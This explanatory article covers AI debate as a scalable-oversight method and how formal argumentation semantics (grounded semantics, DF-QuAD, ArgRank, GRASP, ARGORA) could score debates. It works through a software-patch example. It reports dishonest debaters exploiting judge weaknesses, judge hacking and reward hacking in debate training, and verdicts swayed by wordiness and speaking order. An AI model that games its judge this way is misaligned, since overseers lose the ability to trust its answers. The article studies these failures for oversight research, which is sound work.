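# Formal argumentation semantics as judges of debates between AI systems

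## AI debate and the argument graphs used to score it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may know less than either of them, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. In their version, the judge is a person or a model trained to predict a person's decision.

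Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research that took its present shape in the 1990s, offers a different way to judge debates. Researchers represent a dispute as an argument graph, a diagram whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks or supports. They then apply a semantics, which is a fixed rule for determining from the graph which arguments are accepted, or how strongly. Applying a semantics to the graph of a debate between two AI systems produces a winner without anyone having to pick one.

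### The debate game

In the simplest form of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), and each debater plays only to maximise its own chance of winning. During training, developers would run the game many times between copies of one model and reward the winner. After training, they can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer.

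The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies can expect its opponent to expose the lie, so the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The rules don't require either debater to take the false side, and both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

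"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement would change the judge's mind. A debater who stops defending Bali and proposes Hawaii instead loses. The full set of points and counterpoints forms an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it, without listing all the merits of Alaska. If strong opponents chose every step, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

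Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a rough idea of which problems debate could settle. Suppose the judge can run only polynomial-time checks, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle problems in the class P alone, and problems in NP with a helper who proposes solutions. Adding an opponent who replies to the helper lets the judge settle problems one level of complexity higher, and each further round adds another level. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

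A debate about counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and test whether that last number is prime.

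The theorem assumes perfect debaters, and under the 2018 scheme the honest debater may have to simulate an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

The 2018 paper's only experiment with results used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs with access to the whole digit took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else of it. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one. The judge was an image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. An adversary can still exploit a judge's known weakness every time. The classifier's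 mistakes on random pixels were scattered, but the dishonest debater won mostly by passing digits off as an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not point to a gap to prove that a digit was not an 8.

### Why the judge is the weak point

In the announcement accompanying OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving conceded that "humans might simply be poor judges", either because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe.

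*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about obscure scientific and technical developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with a single advocate produced no gain. Even after the debate, people were wrong on more than four in ten questions, each of which had two possible answers. Debate had less consistent effects when weaker models were the judges. In one set-up it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

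Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation can change a verdict. They generated debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add words, jargon or fallacies, or to exploit first impressions, without changing the facts of the story. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, and it helped the side accusing an innocent suspect as well as the side accusing the culprit. Making speeches wordier had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but too few judges saw each kind of rewriting to establish the effect of any one kind. The researchers had first tested the rewrites on model judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so the 8.6-point shift is for rewrites already selected as persuasive.

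In the same experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This larger difference calls for more caution because the study used only four mystery stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The comparison is therefore between two stories and the other two, and some of the gap could come from the stories themselves.

Model judges have shown similar habits, though which ones depends on the model. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last and could be swayed by the labels given to the two sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported a preference for longer arguments, including worse ones. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of ordinary answers, not debates,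 where neither answer deserved to win. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that the feature always sways the judge, position scored 0.04 or less. Formatting scored between 0.10 and 0.76, and most of the models strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Meta's Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

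Even a bias of a few points can matter, because training rewards whatever wins, and debaters can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of making better arguments. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker model judge. With a critic present, the solver learned less readily to fool the judge, and its accuracy held up through training. This result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless designers restrict the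 players. However, a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error.

### A rule in the judge's place

The 2018 paper includes examples in which a rule, not a person, judges the debate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, fits the debate model if the rules of Go replace the human judge. Each move is a claim about how to win, each reply is an attempt to refute it, and a novice can count the score at the end. The judge in the PSPACE theorem is also an algorithm.

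Both of those judges, though, check a fact when the exchange is over, either the points on a board or whether a number is prime. A semantics for argument graphs has no such fact to check, so it only works out what the given arguments and arrows imply for the claim in dispute. Before it can be applied, the transcript has to be read and the arrows drawn, and in current systems a language model usually does this.

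Designers gain a final step that presentation does not affect, because the rule does not take length, formatting or speaking order as inputs. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank the arguments in a debate from the text alone, and compared the rankings with those that a semantics computed from the underlying graph. When they shuffled the order of the arguments for one of the models, its agreement with the computed ranking generally fell. The computed ranking stayed the same, because shuffling left every attack and support in the graph intact.

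*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use such rules: models that read a whole debate and rank its arguments directly often disagree with one another. But the rules don't keep bias out of the earlier steps. A model that overrates long arguments can still do so when it decides which arguments attack which, or how strong an argument looks on its own, and the rule will pass the error on.

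### Dung's frameworks and grounded semantics

Take a small debate about a software patch. One AI system defends the patch and the other criticises it.

- **r**: the patch is safe.
- **a** attacks r: the patch removes a bounds check (code that stops a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory).
- **b** attacks a: the code that calls this function limits the input length.
- **c** attacks b: a second caller sets no limit.
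- **d** attacks c: the production configuration disables that second caller.

The defender contributes r, b and d, and the critic contributes a and c. The graph is a chain, d → c → b → a → r.

The standard way to analyse such a graph comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. His 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, develops a theory of when an argument is acceptable given the arguments against it. A Dung framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It leaves out everything else, including what the arguments are about.

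A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. In the patch debate, {r, b} is conflict-free. It defends r, because b attacks r's attacker, a, but it does not defend b, because no member attacks b's attacker, c. Adding d gives {r, b, d}, which defends all of its members.

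Grounded semantics is the most cautious of the all-or-nothing rules. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, write it as an iteration that starts from the empty set:

$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = \{x : E_k \text{ defends } x\}$$

The first pass collects the arguments that nothing attacks, since they need no defence. Each later pass adds the arguments that those already collected defend, until a pass adds nothing new. The resulting set is the grounded extension, and its members are the accepted arguments. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either one, no pass adds them, so neither is accepted.

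If the debate ends after c, the first pass yields {c}. The second adds a, because its only attacker is b and c attacks b. The third adds nothing, because r can join only if a member of the set attacks a, and b is not in the set. The argument r is therefore rejected, and the critic wins.

If the defender now adds d, the first pass yields {d}, the second adds b, and the third adds r. The critic's two arguments are out and r is accepted, so a single new argument three steps away from a has reversed the verdict.

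On any chain like this one, the claim is accepted if its defender spoke last and rejected if the critic did. This matters for AI debate because the 2018 design aims for unbranched lines of argument. A human judge can find the last statement weak, but grounded semantics accepts it because nobody attacked it.

Dung's theory also includes less cautious rules. Preferred semantics selects each set that is conflict-free, defends all its members, and cannot be enlarged without losing one of these properties. Stable semantics selects each conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. On a finite graph without cycles, such as the one for the patch debate, both return the same single set as grounded semantics.

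### QBAFs and the DF-QuAD formula

An all-or-nothing rule treats a decisive objection and a far-fetched one alike, and it cannot represent one argument supporting another. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) represents both support and differences in strength. It consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a separate support relation, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes the common pattern of the rules for such graphs, in which an argument starts at its base score, then supporters move it towards 1 and attackers move it towards 0. These rules are called gradual semantics because they give each argument a number instead of a yes or no.

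Systems that combine language models with argumentation often use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD. Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, to support decisions on messy problems with no agreed solution. The "discontinuity" in the title is a jump in score that could occur under an earlier rule, QuAD, when an argument with only attackers gained a supporter of zero strength.

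The computation has two stages, which *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out clearly. First, combine the strengths of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and do the same for its supporters:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_k) = 1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)\cdots(1 - x_k)$$

With nothing to combine, F is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, so each additional one adds something but the total never passes 1. Write $v^-$ for the combined attack on an argument x, $v^+$ for the combined support, and $\tau(x)$ for its base score. The final strength $\sigma(x)$ is then

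$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} \tau(x) & \text{if } v^- = v^+ \\ \tau(x)\,\bigl(1 - (v^- - v^+)\bigr) & \text{if } v^- > v^+ \\ \tau(x) + (1 - \tau(x))(v^+ - v^-) & \text{if } v^+ > v^- \end{cases}$$

When attack and support balance, the argument keeps its base score. A surplus of attack lowers the base score by a fraction equal to the surplus, and a surplus of support closes the gap between the base score and 1 by the same rule. The strengths that go into F are final strengths, so on a graph without cycles the calculation starts from the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim. The same graph and base scores always give the same result.

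Every argument in the patch debate has a base score of 0.5, the neutral value that Sanayei and colleagues also used. Without d, c keeps its base score of 0.5, b scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, a scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and r scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.3125. When d is added with a score of 0.5, c falls to 0.25, b rises to 0.375, a falls to 0.3125, and r rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.3125) = 0.34375, or about 0.344. Applying both rules at each stage of the debate gives the following results.

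| Arguments so far | r under grounded semantics | Strength of r under DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| r | stands | 0.5 |
| r, a | falls | 0.25 |
| r, a, b | stands | 0.375 |
| r, a, b, c | falls | 0.3125 |
| r, a, b, c, d | stands | 0.344 |

The grounded verdict in the second column flips with every move. The strength of r in the third column rises and falls with the verdict, but each change is half the size of the one before, and the strength would approach one third if the chain continued forever. Argument d, which reversed the grounded verdict, raises the strength of r by about 0.03.

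A system needs a cut-off to decide a winner from a claim's strength. Han and colleagues count a claim as true if its strength is at least 0.5, and one of their configurations also gives the claim a starting strength of 0.5. With this cut-off, the patch fails with or without d.

It would fail however well the defender rebutted the critic, short of certainty, and the reason is visible in the formula. With attacks alone, $v^+$ is 0 for every argument, and the three cases collapse into one:

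$$\sigma(x) = \tau(x) \times \prod_{y \text{ attacks } x} (1 - \sigma(y))$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product does too, and $\sigma(x)$ can never exceed $\tau(x)$. Attacking an attacker restores some of the strength that the attacker removed, but never more than it removed. A claim that starts at 0.5 returns to 0.5 only if the strength of all its attackers falls to zero. In the patch debate, that would happen if, for example, b and d both had a base score of 1.

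Much therefore depends on the base score of the claim, r. If the other base scores stay at 0.5, r needs a base score of about 0.73 to reach the cut-off with d in the graph, and 0.8 without it. The argument d changes the outcome only when r's base score is between those two values. Below them, the patch fails whatever the defender says about the second caller, and at 0.8 or above it passes even if the defender says nothing.

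A supporting argument can raise r above its base score, which no chain of ordinary rebuttals can do. Suppose the defender adds an argument for r, say that a week of automated stress tests produced no crash, with the usual base score of 0.5. Support for r now exceeds the attack on it, so the third case of the formula applies, and r rises to about 0.594 with d and 0.563 without it.

The choice of arrow can matter just as much when the words stay the same. Suppose the debate stops after b, "the code that calls this function limits the input length". If the graph shows b as an attack on a, r ends at 0.375 and the patch fails. If the graph shows b as a support for r, which is also a natural reading, b exactly cancels a, so r stays at 0.5 and the patch passes.

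## How proposed systems turn a transcript into a verdict

The patch debate came with its graph already drawn, but a real transcript is prose, so a system has to produce the graph from it. Han and colleagues divide the work into four stages: building the graph, assessing its arguments and relations, applying a semantics, and turning the output into a decision. In most of the systems described here, a language model does the first two stages and a formula does the third, while the fourth varies more.

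Few of these systems take a debate between AI systems as input. Several generate their own arguments about a claim and use no transcript. The system that Han and colleagues tested on 2,186 true-or-false claims about real discussions takes debates between people as input.

### Building the graph

ArgRank comes closest to replacing the judge in AI debate. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues designed it to estimate which party is winning and by how much, then used it to train a debating model. Each utterance becomes a node with an arrow to every other utterance, so the five statements of the patch debate would have 20 arrows. Nobody has to work out in advance which statement answers which. However, ArgRank doesn't break utterances into smaller parts, so a speech with one good point and two bad ones gets a single score.

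GRASP also starts from a given list of arguments and considers every ordered pair. Misra and colleagues tested it on 250 debates in which one model wrote both sides over ten alternating turns, producing 20 arguments per debate. They also tested it on 50 pools of 40 arguments that models had written independently. A model has to score each ordered pair, so a debate of 20 arguments requires 380 scores and a pool of 40 requires 1,560. Misra and colleagues list this growth among the limitations.

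Qnt-Arg, Han and colleagues' system for debates, takes real transcripts as input but builds its graph from arguments that agents write, rather than from the speakers' own sentences. Each speaker has one agent, and all the agents run on the same language model. Each agent receives the whole transcript, plus its speaker's statements in order, then writes one self-contained argument from that speaker's point of view and marks it as supporting or attacking the claim. For each further level, each agent writes two more arguments, one supporting and one attacking an argument from the level above, which may be its own. With N speakers and depth D, the graph has 1 + (2D − 1)N nodes.

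That may fairly summarize a panel with eight speakers, but an AI debate has only two. At depth two the graph would have seven nodes, and only two would bear directly on the claim. The defender of the patch would have to fit the limit on input length and the disabled second caller into one argument, and the critic would have to fit both objections into another. The agents may also add reasons from the model's general knowledge, so the graph can contain points that neither debater made.

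The remaining systems need no transcript. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLM, which takes a single claim and asks a language model for one argument for it and one against. It can then ask for an argument for and against each of those, which makes a tree of seven nodes. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same task to three small open models, but lets each decide how many arguments to write, up to three per node, and whether each one supports or attacks. The system then merges the three trees, either by pooling all the arguments or by combining arguments from different trees that score high enough on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Combining similar arguments matters because DF-QuAD counts repetition as extra evidence, so three copies of an attack of strength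 0.5 combine to 0.875.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles questions with several possible answers. It runs a discussion between copies of a language model, called experts, under a coordinating model called the Orchestrator. Each expert gives its own answer as a main argument, and the experts then add arguments for and against. Each main argument becomes the root of its own tree, after a filter removes near-duplicates. ARGORA doesn't assign the experts opposing sides, so sometimes they all give the same answer, and there are no competing answers to compare using the graph.

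| System | Source of the arguments | Debaters in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| ArgRank | Utterances in a transcript | A language model debating itself |
| GRASP | A list of arguments | One model writing both sides |
| Qnt-Arg | New arguments based on each speaker's statements | People |
| ArgLLM | One model, asked about a claim | None |
| MArgE | Three models, asked about a claim | None |
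| ARGORA | A discussion that the system itself runs | Three copies of one model |

The difference matters when someone cites one of these systems as evidence that a semantics can judge debates. ArgLLM's results measure how well a model can check a claim by arguing with itself in a fixed format, not whether it can read an argument that an opponent has worded to mislead. Ng and colleagues use AI debate with a model judge as a rival method for comparison.

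ArgLLM, ARGORA and Qnt-Arg also restrict the graph to a tree, in which each argument bears on exactly one other. In real debates, an objection often bears on several arguments. If the critic's point about the second caller also weakened the defender's stress tests, a tree would need two copies of that point, and a model could score them differently.

### Scoring the arguments and the arrows

ArgRank takes its scores from a natural language inference model, which developers train to sort pairs of sentences into three classes: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Behind each label are three raw numbers called logits, one per class. ArgRank discards the neutral one and turns the other two into a weight for the arrow from statement i to statement j:

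$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{E_{ij}}}{e^{E_{ij}} + e^{C_{ij}}}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the entailment logit and $C_{ij}$ the contradiction logit. A weight near 1 means strong support, a weight near 0 means a strong attack, and 0.5 is neutral.

Discarding the neutral logit can make two unrelated statements look like an attack. Suppose the model returns 4 for neutral, −1 for contradiction and −3 for entailment. It gives a probability of more than 99% that the statements are unrelated, yet the weight comes out at 0.12, close to a full attack. This could happen often, because many pairs in a fully connected graph are unrelated.

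GRASP (Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation) uses a general-purpose language model to rate how strongly each argument contradicts or attacks each other one, from 0 to 1. In Misra and colleagues' main experiments, the model doesn't rate support. The algorithm instead infers defence from the attack scores, since an argument defends another by attacking its attacker. If $W$ is the matrix of attack scores, the matrix of defence scores is $D = W^2$, where $D_{kj}$ is the sum of $W_{ki}W_{ij}$ over all arguments $i$.

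Neither ArgRank nor GRASP gives arguments a base score, so all arguments start equal. An argument's plausibility affects its rating only through the effects of other arguments on it. A false statement therefore scores well if nothing in the transcript conflicts with it.

The systems that use DF-QuAD need base scores, which come from a model. In ArgLLM, the model that wrote the arguments also rates them. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model gives the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, the claim ends at 0.75, and ArgLLM returns "true". But a difference of 0.15 between the arguments moves the claim only 15% of the way from its base score to 1, so the model must have given the claim a base score of about 0.71. The two arguments added only about 0.04. From a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim would have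 reached only 0.575.

MArgE scores arguments with a separate model, GPT-4o mini, to reduce the bias of a model scoring its own arguments. The scorer is given each argument and the one it responds to, and assigns one of seven verbal labels based on relevance, factuality and ambiguity. A fixed table converts the label to a number. In Ng and colleagues' worked example, two hallucinated arguments receive 0.05 each and have almost no effect. The claim's starting score is either 0.5 or the scorer's rating of its truth. In ARGORA, the Orchestrator assigns all the base scores.

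*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes a successor to ArgLLM that learns its base scores. The claim always starts at 0.5, and a trained model scores the arguments for and against it. Training compares the claim's final strength with the correct answer and works backwards through the DF-QuAD formula to adjust the scores. A second phase trains the model that writes the arguments, rewarding it when the final strength falls in the right range. This ties the scores to the verdicts they produce, but a base score no longer has to match anyone's view of how good the argument is. Optional terms in the training objective encourage similar scores for paraphrases of the same argument.

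Qnt-Arg judges whether an argument is valid separately from whether it bears on its target in the way the arrow indicates. The other DF-QuAD systems treat these as one judgement. In Qnt-Arg, the first judgement becomes the base score and the second becomes a weight on the arrow, so an attack of strength 0.5 along an arrow of weight 0.6 counts as 0.3. The weight can reflect doubt about an arrow, such as whether the remark about input length in the patch debate answers the missing bounds check.

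The full version of Qnt-Arg also uses a separate decision model, which reads the debate and returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The probability it gives the claim becomes the claim's base score. The decision model therefore acts as a holistic judge, meaning a person or model that reads the whole debate and picks a winner directly. Starting the claim at 0.5 instead lowered overall accuracy by 3.7 percentage points in Han and colleagues' tests. In the patch debate, a low or high enough base score decides the outcome regardless of what the defender says about the second caller.

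### Applying the semantics

The remaining steps follow a formula. ArgLLM, MArgE and Qnt-Arg run DF-QuAD from the outer arguments inwards to the claim, and ARGORA does so by default. Qnt-Arg's version multiplies each attacker's or supporter's strength by the weight of its arrow before combining the results. ArgRank and GRASP use their own rules, which can handle graphs with many cycles.

ArgRank applies PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to order web pages. A page ranks high if high-ranking pages link to it, and the algorithm passes rank along the links until the numbers settle. For n statements with weighted arrows, the standard form is

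$$p_j = \frac{1-\delta}{n} + \delta \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}\, p_i$$

where $p_j$ is the rating of statement j and δ is usually 0.85. The ratings add up to 1. The fraction inside the sum means that every statement hands out the same proportion of its rating, divided among the others according to the weights. An attack is therefore only a withheld vote. Whatever the attacker denies its target goes to the other statements, including the target's allies. Two unrelated statements also lend each other some authority, because a neutral weight is 0.5 and not 0.

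In GRASP, every argument starts with strength 1, and the algorithm repeatedly recalculates all the strengths from the previous round's values. For each argument j, it adds up the attack scores, multiplying each by the attacker's current strength, and does the same for the defence scores:

$$\mathrm{Att}_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\, s_i, \qquad \mathrm{Def}_j = \sum_k D_{kj}\, s_k$$

The new strength of j is then

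$$s_j^{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\, s_j + \gamma\, \frac{1 + \beta\, \mathrm{Def}_j}{1 + \alpha\, \mathrm{Att}_j}$$

The numerator grows with the strength of an argument's defenders and the denominator with the strength of its attackers. α and β set how much attack and defence count. The damping constant γ mixes the new value with the old one to keep the values from oscillating. Misra and colleagues used α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9.

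Misra and colleagues prove that the calculation settles on a single answer from any starting strengths within a set range if α and β are small enough. The limit for α is 1 divided by four times the largest total attack on any argument. In the patch debate, where each target has one full-strength attack, that limit is 0.25, but the experiments set α to 1. One argument in their case studies has ten attackers averaging 0.422, which lowers the limit to below 0.06. They treat the constants as settings to tune. The theorem does not cover the settings they ran, though the calculation may still settle there because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

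The patch debate shows how differently these rules can treat the same graph. The table assumes that the four attacks have full strength and that all other pairs of statements are unrelated. Unrelated pairs have a weight of 0.5 in ArgRank and 0 in GRASP. The DF-QuAD column keeps the base scores of 0.5.

| Argument | Side | Grounded | DF-QuAD | ArgRank | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r: the patch is safe | Defender | Accepted | 0.344 | 0.202 | 1.007 |
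| a: it removes a bounds check | Critic | Rejected | 0.313 | 0.190 | 0.629 |
| b: the calling code limits input | Defender | Accepted | 0.375 | 0.193 | 1.067 |
| c: a second caller has no limit | Critic | Rejected | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.500 |
| d: production disables that caller | Defender | Accepted | 0.500 | 0.233 | 1.000 |

All three numerical rules rank the critic's arguments lowest, with c last, but they differ in which arguments they rank highest. DF-QuAD and ArgRank put d, which nobody attacked, first. GRASP puts both b and r above d, because each has a defender whose contribution outweighs its attacker's. With these settings, an argument can score higher by being attacked and defended than by being left alone. That would seem strange to a reader who took the scores to measure how secure each argument is.

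Misra and colleagues describe GRASP as measuring a graded form of structural sufficiency. An argument is structurally sufficient if every stated attacker is itself attacked in the graph. This yes-or-no test considers only an argument's attackers and their attackers. In the full patch debate, every argument except c passes. Argument a passes because c attacks its attacker b, even though d attacks c. Grounded semantics traces the whole chain of attacks and rejects a. GRASP gives a result between the two, in which c's defence still earns a some credit, but only a little because d's attack weakens c.

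### Deciding the winner

ArgRank averages the ratings of each party's statements and compares the averages. In the patch debate, the defender averages 0.209 and the critic 0.186, or 0.53 to 0.47 when rescaled to sum to 1. If the debate had stopped before d, the critic would have led by 0.54 to 0.46. ArgRank and grounded semantics therefore give the same winner at both points, although ArgRank's margin is slim because an attack only withholds support. In long debates, ArgRank can count only each party's latest few statements, which gives a running estimate of who is ahead.

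This rule scores the debaters, whereas DF-QuAD systems usually score the claim. ArgLLM, MArgE and Qnt-Arg call the claim true if its strength is at least 0.5, a cut-off that Freedman and colleagues chose because it seemed suitable and did not tune. On the scores in the table, the defender wins under ArgRank, but the patch fails under DF-QuAD. Besides using different formulas, the two methods measure different things. ArgRank compares the average scores of each side's statements, while the cut-off tests whether the claim itself has recovered from the attacks on it.

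The trained successor to ArgLLM can also return a third verdict, "uncertain", when the claim's strength falls between two cut-offs. For example, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, the patch debate would be undecided at every stage in the first section's table except after the critic's opening objection, when r was 0.25. An "uncertain" verdict is awkward for training debaters, which requires a winner, but it may be the more useful answer for someone deciding whether to install the patch.

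Qnt-Arg's claims are about how people decided a debate, for example that the petitioner won a Supreme Court case or that one side gained more support from the audience. In a public debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model scored the claim that the "for" side had won the audience at 0.385. The graph raised the score to 0.526, over the cut-off, and the "for" side had indeed won. The decisive arguments were two rebuttals that questioned whether the opposing side's emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. With their arrows set to zero, the claim reaches only 0.492. The semantics overturned a holistic judge here, but it relied on a model's guesses about audience psychology.

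GRASP ranks arguments but doesn't pick a winning debater. Misra and colleagues built it to make rankings agree across models, and the rankings agree far more with GRASP than when the models rank the arguments directly. Picking a winner would require another rule, such as comparing the two sides' average strengths or checking which side has the top-ranked argument. A side with one excellent argument and several poor ones might lose under the first rule but win under the second.

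ARGORA has a stage of its own between the strengths and the verdict. Its provisional winner is the answer with the strongest root. The Orchestrator then acts as a holistic judge. It reads the main arguments and a shortened transcript, without the graph or its scores, and states how confident it is in each answer. ARGORA rescales both sets of numbers so that each adds up to 1. If the judge prefers a different answer, its choice replaces the graph's only under three conditions:

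1. The judge's share for its favourite exceeds the graph's share for the graph's favourite by at least a fixed threshold.
2. Deleting a single arrow from the graph would make the judge's favourite win.
3. The deletion lowers a cost, J, compared with leaving the graph alone.

The cost is

$$J = \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{graph}}, p_{\text{judge}}) + \lambda C$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and C is the average change in argument strength that the deletion causes. A larger λ makes the system more reluctant to disturb the graph.

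Suppose ARGORA is considering two answers, "the patch is safe" and "the patch is unsafe", with the same chain of objections under both. The removed bounds check attacks the first answer and supports the second. With base scores of 0.5, "safe" ends at 0.344 and "unsafe" at 0.656. If the judge puts 80% on "safe", that exceeds the graph's score for "unsafe" by 0.144, which may be enough to meet the first condition. But no single deletion makes "safe" win, so the graph's verdict stands however confident the judge is. Deleting the attack on "safe" raises its score only to 0.5, still below 0.656, and deleting the support for "unsafe" lowers its score only to 0.5, still above 0.344.

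When a suitable arrow exists, ARGORA selects it because removing it yields the judge's answer with little disruption. The procedure does not check whether the argument behind the arrow was wrong. Jin and colleagues describe the judge's opinion as structurally independent of the graph, which is true in that the judge sees no scores. But the opinion comes from the same model that set the base scores, so a misconception in that model can affect both. With DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on each of seven test sets.

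A system can also compute a semantics and then leave the decision to a model. Han and colleagues' second method, Qlt-Arg, does this with retrieved evidence. A model marks which items contradict each other, a decision model rates their credibility, and an arrow runs from the more credible item of each contradictory pair to the less credible one. Grounded semantics determines which items are accepted. A language model then reads all the evidence, including the rejected items, along with the credibility scores and the list of accepted items, and gives the answer. In tests with ten items per question, grounded semantics accepted every item in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the test set, so the list usually gave the final model no reason to prefer one item over another.

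*Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) uses the vocabulary of argumentation but seems to describe a different kind of system. Two expert models defend competing answers, each arguing only for an answer it believes, and a weaker third model picks the winner by "Dialectic Argumentation". This is much closer to AI debate than a tree of pros and cons is, because the opponents actually disagree and the judge is weaker than they are. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), a weaker model that reads only text similarly judges experts arguing about images.

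The abstract of the 2026 paper mentions neither an argument graph nor a semantics, but an earlier paper gives a better idea of what "dialectic argumentation" means. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to extract relevant passages from a set of documents, explain whether each one bears on the question, combine the explanations into a single neutral argument, and state an answer. The model does all of this in prose, with no weighted arrows and no formula to determine which passage prevails. If the judge in the later framework works the same way, dialectic argumentation is a way of prompting a holistic judge, and the winner is whichever answer that judge's reasoning reaches.

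## Whether the same debate gets the same verdict

A developer who gave the patch debate to several judges would want the same winner each time. That depends on three properties. Determinism means the same graph always gives the same result. Agreement between judges means models working independently on one debate reach similar results. Agreement between semantics means different rules, applied to one graph, produce the same winner. A system can have one of these without the others, and most of the evidence for computed verdicts concerns agreement between judges.

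### Running the same judge twice

On a graph without cycles, a rule such as DF-QuAD has only one possible answer. If arguments attack one another in a loop, their strengths have to be recalculated until they stop changing, and sometimes they never do. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) therefore defines gradual semantics so that a final strength can be undefined, and a debate system would need a fallback for that case.

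Holistic model judges can change their verdicts even when developers try to remove every source of variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) fixed the versions of two judge models and set their temperature to 0, which should make a model pick its most likely next word every time. Both still changed some individual verdicts when they judged the same items again. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs, but that comparison was between a stronger and a weaker model, and it pooled many items, which isn't possible when judging a single debate.

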